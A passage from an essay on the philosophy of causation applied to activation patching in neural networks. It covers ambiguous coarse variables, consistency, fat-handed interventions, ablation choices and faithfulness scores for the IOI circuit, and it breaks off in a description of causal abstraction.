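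An ambiguous variable can also mislead researchers who never intervene. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, consider a data set that records total cholesterol and two illnesses, one caused by HDL and the other by LDL. The illnesses are independent of each other, but each correlates with total cholesterol, so standard search algorithms will infer that the illnesses cause the cholesterol level. Patching avoids this mistake because the network's wiring is known, but a coarse variable is still ambiguous.

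### Whether consistency is an assumption or a theorem

Epidemiologists discuss the same problem under the name of consistency. Let $T$ be the treatment a person actually received, $Y$ the actual outcome, and $Y_t$ the outcome that would have followed if someone had set the treatment to $t$. The consistency assumption, as *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* states it for individuals, is

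$$Y_t = Y \quad \text{whenever } T = t$$

The equation presupposes that $Y_t$ has one value. If the treatment comes in several versions, and $Y_{t,k}$ is the outcome under version $k$, then all versions must agree:

$$Y_{t,k} = Y_{t,k'} \quad \text{for all versions } k \text{ and } k'$$

*Extending the sufficient component cause model* notes that epidemiologists also call this requirement treatment variation irrelevance. It is easy to violate. Mothers who start breastfeeding may stop after a week or continue for months, and may or may not supplement the milk, so "starting breastfeeding" may not have a single effect on an infant's weight. VanderWeele and Hernán (2013) point out in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* that researchers also create a treatment with several versions when they coarsen a variable, for instance to "high" and "low". They also describe settings in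 which ignoring the versions does no harm. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* states the requirement more mildly, allowing versions to differ as long as the differences do not meaningfully change the effect.

The closest case to patching is a mediator, a variable through which a treatment works. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses EXACT, a trial that compared rehabilitation with advice alone. The proposed mediator was physical activity, classed as low or high. To estimate how much of the benefit passed through activity, the researchers had to assume that every way of bringing a patient to a given activity level would have the same effect on lower-limb function. The paper concedes that this assumption held only approximately at best.

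The longest argument has been about obesity. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected that studies of obesity and mortality do not specify how anyone would change a person's body mass index. Different methods may lead to different risks of death even if the person ends up with the same index. In their view, such studies violate consistency, which is necessary for meaningful causal inference.

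Pearl (2018), in a reply also titled *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, answered that consistency cannot be violated, because it is a theorem of structural causal models. Suppose the model determines a person's outcome as $Y = f(X, u)$, where $u$ stands for everything else about that person. Setting $X$ to $x$ does not change $f$, so $Y_x = f(x, u)$. If $X$ already had the value $x$, the actual outcome was also $f(x, u)$, so the two outcomes are equal however $X$ came to have that value.

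For Pearl, $do(X = x)$ therefore does not specify how $X$ is set to $x$. Means such as diet and exercise may have side effects of their own, but these belong in the model as separate paths. Researchers ask what smoking does to the lungs even if they can vary only cigarette advertising, and the answer is useful because it holds across countries where advertising works differently. The earlier paper *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* makes the same argument against Cole and Frangakis and against VanderWeele, who had treated consistency as an assumption that rules out side effects.

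The theorem does not cover total cholesterol, because its proof needs a function $f$ that takes $X$ as an input, and when HDL and LDL have opposite effects, no function of the total alone gives the risk of heart disease. This is compatible with Pearl's text. He acknowledges that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which a vector of many factors would describe better. He also says that a partly specified action, such as painting a wall "red or blue", yields a range of values unless one adds further assumptions. Setting total cholesterol to medium is such an action. So Pearl is right about variables to which the rest of the system responds, but Hernán and Taubman's worry still applies to a summary of such variables.

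Dong separates the two problems. When two studies disagree about the effect of $X$ on $Y$, the effect itself may be undefined, or it may be well defined while at least one study used an intervention that was not ideal. Better statistics can sometimes repair the latter, whereas an undefined effect usually calls for different variables. Dong therefore proposes that an intervention is well defined for a given study under two conditions:

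- the effect of interest is sufficiently determinate under conceivable ideal interventions;
- the researchers can identify that effect from the intervention they have, directly or indirectly.

On this account, an intervention can be well defined without being ideal, and even an ideal intervention on total cholesterol is ill defined if the outcome is heart disease. Researchers cannot remove the ambiguity by holding LDL fixed while they change the total, because they would then be changing HDL. Dong does not conclude that researchers should always choose the finest variables, because coarse ones are easier to measure and cover more cases, which may justify a moderate amount of ambiguity. Biodiversity, for example, is a poor cause of an ecosystem's stability in general, because equally diverse habitats can differ in how their species interact. It may still serve as a cause among habitats whose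 species interact in similar ways.

### Exact vectors and the labels researchers give them

Patching with an exact vector trivially satisfies consistency, because there is only one version of the treatment and the later layers serve as Pearl's function $f$. The theorem corresponds to a common software check, in which a researcher copies an activation from the clean run back into the same run and confirms that the output doesn't change: $Y(a, M(a)) = Y(a)$.

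The ambiguity comes from the label a researcher gives to a site's content. Suppose a site holds two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the researcher labels the content by their sum. The corrupted run gives $(0, 0)$, and clean runs give vectors whose sum is 3.

| Vector at the site | Sum | Output of a step that reads $h_1 - h_2$ | Output of a step that reads $h_1 + h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
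| (1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the later step reads the difference, the sentence "setting the sum to 3 changes the output" doesn't specify a definite effect. A researcher whose clean prompts all produce $(1, 2)$ will find that the patch lowers the output by 1, and repeating the experiment on similar prompts will give the same result. A colleague whose prompts produce $(2, 1)$ will find an increase of 1. If they pool their prompts in equal numbers, the average effect is 0, although the patch changed the output on every prompt. If the later step reads the sum instead, the patch has the same effect for all three clean vectors, so describing it by the sum alone causes no ambiguity.

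The same reasoning covers longer vectors when both the label and the later step are linear. Let the label be $c \cdot h$, for some fixed vector $c$, and let the later step read $w \cdot h$. Split $w$ into a part along $c$ and a part $w_\perp$ at right angles to it, so that

$$w \cdot h = \alpha\,(c \cdot h) + w_\perp \cdot h$$

The label determines the first term on the right, so it determines the effect only if the second term is the same for every vector that fits the label. That can happen because $w_\perp$ is zero, in which case whatever the label leaves out has no effect. It can also happen because the vectors in the test set do not vary along $w_\perp$, in which case the claim may fail on other prompts. The results on the original test set are the same in both cases.

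Whether a determinate effect is likely depends on the system. Causal search methods usually assume that no independence is due to a numerical coincidence. Spirtes and Scheines observe that, under this assumption, the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease cannot be determinate, because both mixtures would need exactly the same risk. They had to weaken the assumption to allow for such cases. In a network, the equality need not be a coincidence, since the trained weights may make later computation depend on only a few directions of a vector. A researcher can check the weights for this.

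"Head 9.9 carries the name Mary" is a module-level claim. The head's output could carry the name strongly or weakly, depending on how much the head attends to "Mary". It could also carry other information from that position, such as whether the name came first or second in the sentence. A head in GPT-2 small writes to at most 64 dimensions of the residual stream. A claim that specifies the output along one dimension leaves up to 63 others unspecified, and later heads and MLPs may read any of them.

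Claims about finer sites can also be ambiguous. "The head attends to Mary" could describe an attention weight of 0.6 or 0.9 on that name, with the remaining weight anywhere else in the sentence. The ambiguity comes from how much a description omits, and there is more to omit when the site is larger. A claim about a single neuron that states the neuron's value omits nothing about the site. Ambiguity is a different problem from fat-handedness, in which a patch also changes other causes of the outcome. A patch can be fat-handed even if the researcher has specified its value exactly.

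### Several ways to remove a component

Claims about removing a component have many versions too. A program cannot simply take a head out of a transformer, because the later layers expect a vector from it. The researcher has to put something in its place:

- zeros, which delete everything in the head's output;
- an average over many prompts, which keeps whatever is the same on all of them and deletes what varies;
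- the head's output on a corrupted prompt, as in noising, which also keeps what the prompts share but introduces details of the corrupted prompt (Miller and colleagues, below, call this resampling).

"Removing the head" is a treatment with several versions, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* how much the choice of version can matter. They list six choices that define an ablation: how finely to divide the model, whether to replace components or connections, what replacement value to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to do so inside or outside the circuit. Each of the seven earlier studies they compare used a different combination.

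In one of their cases, the model Pythia-2.8B has to say whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced the activations of the whole model with averages, it was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing among three sports. When they used activations from a corrupted prompt instead, it was right 0% of the time, because that prompt always named an athlete from another sport. Both replacements removed all the relevant information, but the corrupted prompt also supplied a wrong answer.

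The choice of replacement signal can even change which connections count as part of a circuit. Miller and colleagues tested this on a tiny transformer whose weights were translated from a known program, so we know exactly how it works. At every position in a string of letters, it outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input of a given length. Replacing its signal with the signal from another input of that length therefore changes nothing, which suggests that the connection is not part of the circuit. The connection does count as part of the circuit when the signal is replaced with zeros, because this removes the position information.

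Earlier researchers defined the correct circuit by the zero method, then graded three search algorithms that used or approximated resampling. None of the algorithms fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit that resampling implies, and had them all work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly. The algorithms had seemed to be wrong because they removed connections differently from the method used to define the correct circuit.

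For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's logit difference that survives when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% came from replacing the outputs of heads with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Changing one choice at a time had these effects:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With specific token positions, the median was well over 100%, which means that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does.
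- Resampling gave lower scores than averages. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for connections.
- Ablating at all token positions lowered the score.
- Averages over more corrupted prompts gave higher scores.
- Sentences that mention the repeated name first ("John and Mary ... John") scored higher than those that mention it second.

Switching from ablating heads to ablating connections changes what is removed as well as the level of detail. If only heads outside the circuit are ablated, the heads inside it can still affect one another through connections that the hypothesis leaves out. Ablating connections removes those links too. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections, so Miller and colleagues consider ablating connections the better match for the hypothesis. They find it worrying that this is the test with a score so far above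 100%.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a faithfulness of 100%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores on the same data. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but failed to match it on many individual prompts.

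A defender of the site view can accept all these numbers, since each is correct for the procedure that produced it. Miller and colleagues similarly argue that the ablation partly defines the task, so a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all should use zeros, and one who takes that behavior for granted should use averages. But then "the circuit is 87% faithful" is true only if the procedure is specified, and a reader has to check all six choices before comparing the score with one from another study.

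### How much results vary from prompt to prompt

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable circuits are when such choices and the data change. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on IOI, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt.

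Exact patching of single connections in GPT-2 small showed that a connection's effect varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation often about half its mean. With attribution patching, a fast method that estimates effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Some of the variation in published circuits therefore comes from the approximation, but a good deal remains with exact patching.

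Méloux and colleagues tested how this affects whole circuits by resampling each original data set 100 times, with replacement, and searching for a circuit in each new data set with a refined version of attribution patching. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections. The average was 0.67 for IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.39 for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task for which they tabulate the average, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small reached 0.8, with an average of 1.

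Some of the comparisons change only the replacement value. On Greater-Than in the instruction-trained Llama model, replacing activations with averages gave a circuit of 28 connections, and replacing them with corrupted activations gave one of 16. The Jaccard index was 0.571, or 16/28, so the smaller circuit must lie entirely within the larger. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts. On subject-verb agreement, the same change affected only one connection out of 25, but both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of the prompts, which makes their similarity less reassuring. A further change on Greater-Than, taking the median of a connection's scores across prompts instead of their sum, gave a circuit of 10 connections. This circuit shared only 3 connections with the circuit of 28 and reproduced the model's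 answers about as well.

Méloux and colleagues also varied many settings at once and collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and only four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. One of the four runs from head 9.9 directly to the logits. Head 9.9 therefore contributes to choosing a year as well as moving names in the IOI task, which is a reason to treat "name mover" as a description of what its output does on IOI prompts.

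These results show that the choice of version matters in practice, but only some of the variation is ambiguity in Spirtes and Scheines's sense. Méloux and colleagues caution that some of it may be noise from finite samples or from the approximation. A discrete cut-off magnifies small differences, since a connection just above the threshold in one data set may fall just below it in the next. The exact scores also vary because each depends on the prompt that receives the patch as well as on the vector patched in, and both changed from one score to the next. Dong distinguishes these two reasons why a variable may have no determinate effect. Different states may realise the same value, as with cholesterol, or the same state may act differently in different contexts.

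An experiment can separate the two by keeping the receiving prompt fixed and patching in vectors from many other prompts that share the label. Causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about circuits, works this way. In Miller and colleagues' illustration, the claim is that a component detects whether a number is even. The researcher replaces the component's activation with one from a different even number. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same. If the output changes, "even" was too coarse a description of what the later steps use, just as "medium" was too coarse for the patient's cholesterol.

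## The view that patching a module changes several causes at once

A patch with an exact value can still mislead if it changes something besides the variable the claim is about. Philosophers call an intervention on $X$ fat-handed if it also changes other causes of the outcome $Y$ by routes that bypass $X$. Suppose a pill lowers blood pressure and also thins the blood. If patients who take it have fewer strokes, we can't conclude that lower blood pressure prevents strokes, because the thinner blood alone might have prevented them.

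A fat-handed intervention on $X$ breaks the second of the three conditions on an ideal intervention, that the intervention affects the outcome only through $X$. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel, in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, call an intervention that meets this condition surgical, and distinguish this from overriding the usual causes of $X$. A patch always overrides the usual causes of the value at its site, but that does not make it surgical.

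Effects that spread out from $X$ itself do not make an intervention fat-handed. Under Woodward's definition, which Krickel quotes in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, an intervention on $X$ is fat-handed only if it affects variables off the route from $X$ to $Y$. If lower blood pressure protects the kidneys, and healthy kidneys prevent strokes, this protection is part of blood pressure's effect on strokes. Similarly, a patch on a head's output may alter dozens of later heads and still be surgical, since it reaches all of them through that output.

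### How this differs from ambiguity

An intervention is fat-handed when a single act changes several causes. This differs from ambiguity, where one coarse value, such as a medium cholesterol level, can be realised in several ways. Dong notes that the cholesterol problem would remain even without any confounding, because it comes from the variable itself rather than from how anyone manipulates it.

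Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* gives the temperature of a gas as an example of an unambiguous coarse variable. Many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, but nearly all of them have the same effect on its pressure. Woodward requires this uniformity before an upper-level variable can count as a cause. Temperature therefore has a definite effect on pressure, but an experimenter who warms the gas and pushes in a piston at the same time will get the wrong figure for that effect, because the piston also changes the pressure.

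Causal scrubbing, which swaps in other vectors with the same label, can reveal ambiguity. A researcher can check for fat-handedness by repeating the patch while holding the other suspected cause fixed.

### Wholes and their parts

Philosophers of biology have debated for years whether an intervention on a whole can ever avoid being fat-handed. The debate goes back to Carl Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007), in which he asked how scientists establish that a part belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour. His answer was mutual manipulability, meaning that researchers can change the behaviour by intervening on the part, and change the part by intervening on the behaviour. For instance, interfering with a mouse's hippocampus changes how it navigates a maze, and having the mouse navigate one changes the activity of its hippocampus. Craver described both as ideal interventions in Woodward's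 sense. He also held that the part helps constitute the behaviour rather than causing it.

Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that this combination is impossible. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when something touches them. The movement consists of a release of potassium in certain cells, a drop in pressure and a collapse of tissue. The argument goes like this:

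1. The movement cannot change unless at least one of the processes that make it up changes. In philosophers' terms, the movement supervenes on those processes.
2. Whatever changes the movement, such as a touch, therefore also changes one of the processes.
3. A whole and its parts are not related as cause and effect. So the touch does not reach the process by way of the movement, or the movement by way of the process.
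4. The touch must reach them along two separate routes, which makes it a common cause of both.
5. An ideal intervention on the movement, with respect to the process, may not have a separate route to the process. So there are no such interventions.

The argument applies to interventions on the whole, but not necessarily to interventions on its parts. A process in the cells can change without any change in the movement, so an intervention on a part may still be surgical. The philosopher Bert Leuridan avoided the argument's conclusion by denying step 3, but this implies that each part and the whole cause one another simultaneously, which few other philosophers in the debate accept.

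Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, shows that a similar argument applies to later outcomes, which matters for activation patching because it measures a layer's effect on a later logit, not on the layer's own neurons. Whether a gun fires supervenes on the states of the particles that compose it, and those particles influence the victim's body by routes that bypass the firing. Read strictly, Woodward's original definition then implies that firing the gun does not cause the death. Leaving the particles out of the model doesn't help, because the definition forbids bypassing routes whether or not the model includes them. By the same reasoning, a layer distinct from its neurons could never affect the output.

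In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), Woodward replied that arguments of this type require holding the wrong variables fixed. His revised definition allows an intervention on $X$ to also change the variables on which $X$ supervenes. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that the lower-level variable is not a confounder. An intervention on the upper-level variable changes its realiser at the same time, to fit the new value.

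The exemption solves the problem of the gun, but Baumgartner and Gebharter show that it makes wholes and parts count as causes of each other after all, unless one adds that a cause must be able to change strictly before its effect. Even then, seeing a whole and a part change together is weak evidence that the part belongs to the whole, since a fat-handed intervention on two unrelated things would look the same. They therefore propose a criterion based on whether the two can be changed separately. If every known cause of the leaf movement also changes something in the cells, the best explanation is that those cell processes make up the movement.

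Baumgartner and colleagues also object that the exemption cannot be used to discover parts, because one must already know that the whole supervenes on the part to know that the exemption applies. Blanchard objects that applying the exemption means crediting wholes with abilities that belong only to their parts.

### The 2021 reply and the answer to it

Craver, Glennan and Povich distinguish two kinds of fat-handedness in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. The harmful kind occurs when an intervention changes two variables that could each affect the outcome independently. The other kind occurs when an intervention changes a whole and its part, where the second change is unavoidable and the two are not rival causes.

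They also stop asking for interventions on the whole. A behaviour, on their revised account, is a process with a beginning and an end, such as a worm backing away after a tap on the head. Three experiments can show that a neuron belongs to the mechanism:

- tap the worm while silencing the neuron, and see whether the retreat fails or changes;
- stimulate the neuron without a tap, and see whether the worm retreats;
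- tap the worm, and record the neuron as the worm retreats.

The neuron's activity must also match across the experiments. Researchers learn nothing about taps by making the neuron fire so fast that it dies, because a tap never makes it fire that fast. If all the conditions hold, the neuron is a causal step between the tap and the retreat.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, answer that this abandons the original project. Finding the steps between an input and an output is ordinary causal discovery, and it no longer explains how a whole depends on its parts. They also construct a system that passes all the tests although no influence ever travels from the input through the part to the output. The input acts through another component, and the part's role depends on the background:

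| Background | Does the input affect the part? | Does the part affect the output? |
|---|---|---|
| First | No, the part is always on | Yes |
| Second | No | Yes |
| Third | Yes | No |

Researchers could do the silencing experiment in the first background, the stimulation experiment in the second and the recording experiment in the third. Each would succeed, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the part is a link in the chain.

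Patching has close counterparts to the three experiments, though the comparison is an extrapolation. Noising resembles silencing, denoising resembles stimulation, and storing the activations of the clean run resembles recording. The values match automatically because the patch installs a value the network computed.

This also means that the counterexample doesn't apply to patching, as long as the two prompts differ in the input and not in the background. In the first background, the part is on whether or not the input is present, so noising would replace "on" with "on" and the output would not change. Overwriting the part with zero would change the output, because it would force the part into a state that the input never produces in that background. The false result is therefore a greater risk for zero ablation than for a patch between matched prompts.

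### A head output that carries several features

Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* applies Woodward's account of causation to language models and compares interventions on these models with drugs and brain stimulation in neuroscience. Whether a patch is fat-handed, meaning that it changes several causes at once, is a further question. The answers below are arguments from the philosophers' definitions, tested with small calculations rather than experiments on networks.

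A head's output might contain two signals, one for a name and one for whether that name came first in the sentence. Suppose both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and later steps add twice the name signal plus the position signal to the score. Patching the head's clean output into the corrupted run then raises the score by 3. The patch copies the vector exactly and gives the same result every time, but a researcher who reports that the name raises the score by 3 is wrong, because the name accounts for only 2.

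The patch is surgical if $X$ is the head's output, but fat-handed if $X$ is the name signal. Woodward's exemption does not apply in the second case because the name signal is not made up of the position signal. Each signal can affect the score independently, which is the harmful case that Craver and colleagues describe.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a model that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies. The researchers replace the output of one MLP with its value from another run. If the logit for "vacuum cleaner" rises enough to change the model's prediction, they conclude that the patched activation drives the prediction. This conclusion is valid if "activation" means the entire vector, but it doesn't show that the MLP's detection of a steady hum drives the prediction, since the vector might also carry the loudness of the recording.

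Choosing better prompts can remove the problem. If the clean and corrupted sentences differ in the name but not in its position, the position signal is the same in both, so the patch does not change it. A subspace patch along the name direction would also work if the researcher has found the right direction.

Patching a single connection is less reliable. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this "more surgical" than patching the component that sends the signal, but the receiving component still gets both the name and the position, so the patch isolates the name only if that component doesn't use the position.

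### A module and its own coordinates

Overwriting a head's output is the most harmless case of changing many things at once, as long as "the head's output" just means the complete list of its 768 coordinates. It may sound like the clearest case of a fat hand, but the strict definition allows it, because the argument about wholes and parts applies only if the whole is distinct from its parts.

The exemption is needed when the module-level variable is coarser than the list of coordinates, for example when it is the sum of two coordinates, $S = h_1 + h_2$. Changing $S$ requires changing $h_1$ or $h_2$, and both have their own connections to later layers. Woodward's revised definition permits this change because $S$ supervenes on the two coordinates. Different ways of setting $S$ may still have different effects, and the exemption does not resolve that ambiguity.

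The objection that one must know about the supervenience in advance has little force here, because a programmer can read off which numbers make up a vector, whereas a biologist has to discover which cells make up a leaf's movement. The objection does have force if the module-level variable is a hypothesis, such as "the head's confidence that the answer is Mary", because the researcher does not know which coordinates realise it.

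Blanchard's objection, however, applies directly to patching. Suppose that only one of the 768 coordinates in the head's output influences the answer. Patching the whole vector changes the answer, so the head's output is a cause of it on Woodward's revised definition. That claim is true even though the patch also changed 767 coordinates that have no effect, but it doesn't identify the one that does.

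### A shared normalisation step

Because all the coordinates of the residual stream share one normalisation scale, changing any of them can alter what the next step receives from the others. A vector of two numbers is enough to show this. Let normalisation scale it to length 1:

$$s = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2} \qquad n_1 = x_1/s \qquad n_2 = x_2/s$$

Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, normalizes it to (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher patches the 3 to 0, the length falls to 4 and the result is (0, 1). The second number has risen from 0.8 to 1, although the researcher did not patch it. GPT-2's normalization also subtracts the mean. The example omits this step because it would turn any two unequal numbers into −1 and 1.

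Suppose that the next step computes $n_1 + 3n_2$.

| Intervention | $(x_1, x_2)$ | Scale $s$ | $(n_1, n_2)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 |
| Set $x_1$ to 0 | (0, 4) | 4 | (0, 1) | 3.0 |
| Set $x_1$ to 0 and hold $s$ at 5 | (0, 4) | 5 | (0, 0.8) | 2.4 |
| Set $n_1$ to 0 after normalisation | (3, 4) | 5 | (0, 0.8) | 2.4 |

The ordinary patch has no effect on the output, because the loss of $n_1$ and the rise in $n_2$ cancel exactly. With the scale held at its old value, the same patch lowers the output by 0.6. These results leave open whether the rise in $n_2$ is a side effect of the patch or part of what $x_1$ does.

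If the model of the network leaves out the scale, the rise is an effect of $x_1$. Changing $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ fixed changes $n_2$, so $x_1$ is a direct cause of $n_2$, and the full effect of $x_1$ on the output is zero. If the model includes the scale, $x_1$ affects $n_2$ only through $s$, and holding $s$ at 5 blocks that effect. The rise is then an effect of the change in scale. A researcher who wants to know what $x_1$ contributes at the usual scale will treat the rise as a side effect and report −0.6, while one who wants to know how the network would behave with $x_1$ at 0 has to include it and will report no change.

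In both models, however, the patch is surgical with respect to $x_1$, because the scale $s$ is downstream of $x_1$. It is fat-handed with respect to $n_1$, because it also changes $n_2$ by a route that bypasses $n_1$. Deleting $s$ from the diagram prevents the researcher from describing the two routes separately, but the patch is still fat-handed with respect to $n_1$, because Woodward's definition of an intervention is not relative to a set of variables.

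Woodward's exemption doesn't obviously apply either. The program computes the scale as a separate number, which code can overwrite without changing the coordinates, even though the length of a vector arguably supervenes on its coordinates, since it cannot change unless one of them does. According to Baumgartner and Casini, Woodward holds that the two effects of a genuine common cause must be independently fixable. By that test $n_1$ and $n_2$ are separate effects, because a researcher can set either one after normalisation without changing the other. The rise in $n_2$ is therefore avoidable, unlike the change in a module's own coordinates.

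When a patch is followed by normalisation, its effect on the unpatched coordinates depends on how many coordinates it replaces and with what values. Suppose normalisation divides a vector by its length, and all 768 coordinates are equally large. Setting one to zero makes the others about 0.07% larger after normalisation, while setting half to zero makes the rest 41% larger. In the vector (3, 4), patching the 3 to −3 instead of 0 leaves the length at 5, so the second number is still 0.8 after normalisation.

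Nanda's *Attribution Patching* reports that a linear approximation to patching is decent for "small" activations such as head outputs and bad for "big" ones such as the residual stream. A shifting scale may be one reason, though other nonlinear steps could produce the same pattern. Holding the scale fixed, as McGrath and colleagues did for direct effects, avoids this problem but cannot show how the network behaves when the scale can change.

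Choosing a finer site does not always solve this problem. The patch that set $x_1$ to 0 replaced a single number, the smallest possible site, and it still changed the signal from its neighbour.

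## The view that the right grain has to be found by test

Whether a claim about a site is ambiguous, and whether a patch on it is fat-handed, depends on what the later layers read and not on the site's size alone. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers therefore favour no grain in advance. They accept a coarse variable if all the states that realise a given value of it have the same effect on the outcome of interest, and they would test this by experiment. Total cholesterol, for example, would meet this standard if only the total affected heart disease, but not if HDL and LDL had opposite effects.

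Applying the philosophers' arguments to patching is again an extrapolation, whereas the mathematical work that follows them concerns neural networks from the start.

### When the details stop mattering

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things. A trainer shows it a scarlet square and it pecks. The square's scarlet color is in one sense a cause, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue square. But "red" describes the cause better, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson square.

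Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, generalises the example with a relation called conditional irrelevance. Let $U$ be a coarse variable, $L$ a set of finer variables and $E$ the effect. $L$ is irrelevant to $E$ conditional on $U$ if three things hold:

1. some interventions on $U$ change $E$;
2. some interventions on $L$ change $E$;
3. once an intervention has fixed $U$, further interventions on $L$ that are consistent with that value never change $E$.

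The third condition requires every shade of red to make the pigeon peck, not just a few. It is also relative to the effect, so the exact shade may be irrelevant to pecking and still matter for something else the pigeon does. In a network, causal scrubbing tests this condition by swapping in vectors that share the coarse value.

Irrelevance can also be partial. In *Batter (Man)ing Fundamentalism*, a 2023 draft, Woodward gives the example of the equations for fluid flow, which need a few numbers from molecular physics, such as the viscosity, but little else about the molecules. Woodward also concedes in the draft that the definition provides no method for finding the coarse variables.

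Coarse variables can be useful even when all of a network's weights are known. On Woodward's account, an explanation has to show what the outcome depends on, and it is not enough that the outcome follows in principle from something already known. Woodward recalls that Richard Feynman said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory that governs electrons.

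Woodward had proposed more general criteria for choosing variables in 2016. As Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists them, a researcher should look for variables that:

1. are well-defined targets, so that there is a clear answer to what would happen if someone manipulated them;
2. have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest;
3. can in principle take any value whatever values the other variables have;
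4. satisfy the causal Markov condition, roughly that a variable's direct causes make it independent of everything except its own effects;
5. allow relationships that are as close to deterministic as possible;
6. take part in relationships that remain stable when background conditions change;
7. produce a causal graph that represents the dependencies accurately.

Several of these demands do little to help choose between sites in a network, because an exact activation vector is a well-defined target with deterministic effects whether it has one coordinate or 768. The demand for unambiguous effects is more useful, because it applies to the label a researcher gives the vector. The demand for stability is also more useful, since a head whose effect differs greatly between denoising and noising meets it poorly. The demand for independence rules out a graph that treats a vector and the sum of its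 coordinates as two separate causes.

### Whether interventionism can pick a level

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that Woodward's theory cannot explain why one level is better than another. The theory allows almost anything to be a variable, provided it can take at least two values. Franklin-Hall uses this freedom to find, for each standard that is supposed to favour the right level, a variable that meets the standard but yields an explanation no scientist would give.

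Woodward's earlier standard, proportionality, required a cause whose alternative values go with alternative effects. In the pigeon example, a variable with the two values "scarlet" and "cyan" meets this standard, since the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the standard does not favour "red". One could also require the variable to cover every circumstance that leads to pecking. But if the pigeon pecks when someone tickles it or offers it food as well, the best explanation would be that it saw something red, or felt a tickle, or was offered food, which is too vague to be useful. Franklin-Hall argues that requiring stability too does not fix this.

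The IOI circuit has a similarly vague variable, "at least one head copied the name Mary". It covers both the name mover heads and the backup heads, and it predicts the answer better than any claim about head 9.9 alone, but it leaves out which head did the copying.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that the objection rests on a misreading of the standard. For an interventionist, an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "Red" does this better than "scarlet rather than cyan", which gives no information about most other colours, and better than "red, or a tickle, or food", which does not specify which factor someone could have altered.

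Woodward adds a reason that also applies well to networks. The colour of the target and the tickling are distinct variables because an experimenter can set either without the other. They also act through separate pathways, so a blindfold would block the effect of the colour but not that of the tickling. A single "or" variable that combines them cannot represent both pathways. Attention heads are distinct in the same sense, since a program can patch one without patching its neighbours.

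These replies succeed against variables that lump separate causes together. They are less useful for ranking nested variables, such as a head's output and a direction within it. For nested variables, Woodward claims only that a coarse explanation is no worse than a fine one, provided the fine details are conditionally irrelevant. Several grains can therefore be acceptable under the theory, and Franklin-Hall is right that it does not always identify a single best one. Dong suggests replacing the question "Is X a cause?" with whether to use X as a cause in a particular kind of study, so the answer can vary by study.

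### Comparing a network with a simpler model

Causal abstraction gives a similar idea a mathematical form. It relates a detailed causal model, here the network, to a simpler one, usually an algorithm that a person can understand. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the general theory. The test has six steps:

1. Write down the detailed model $L$ and the simple model $H$.
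2. Assign to each variable of $H$ its own group of variables in $L$, with no overlaps. Some variables of $L$ may belong to no group, and the simple model ignores them.
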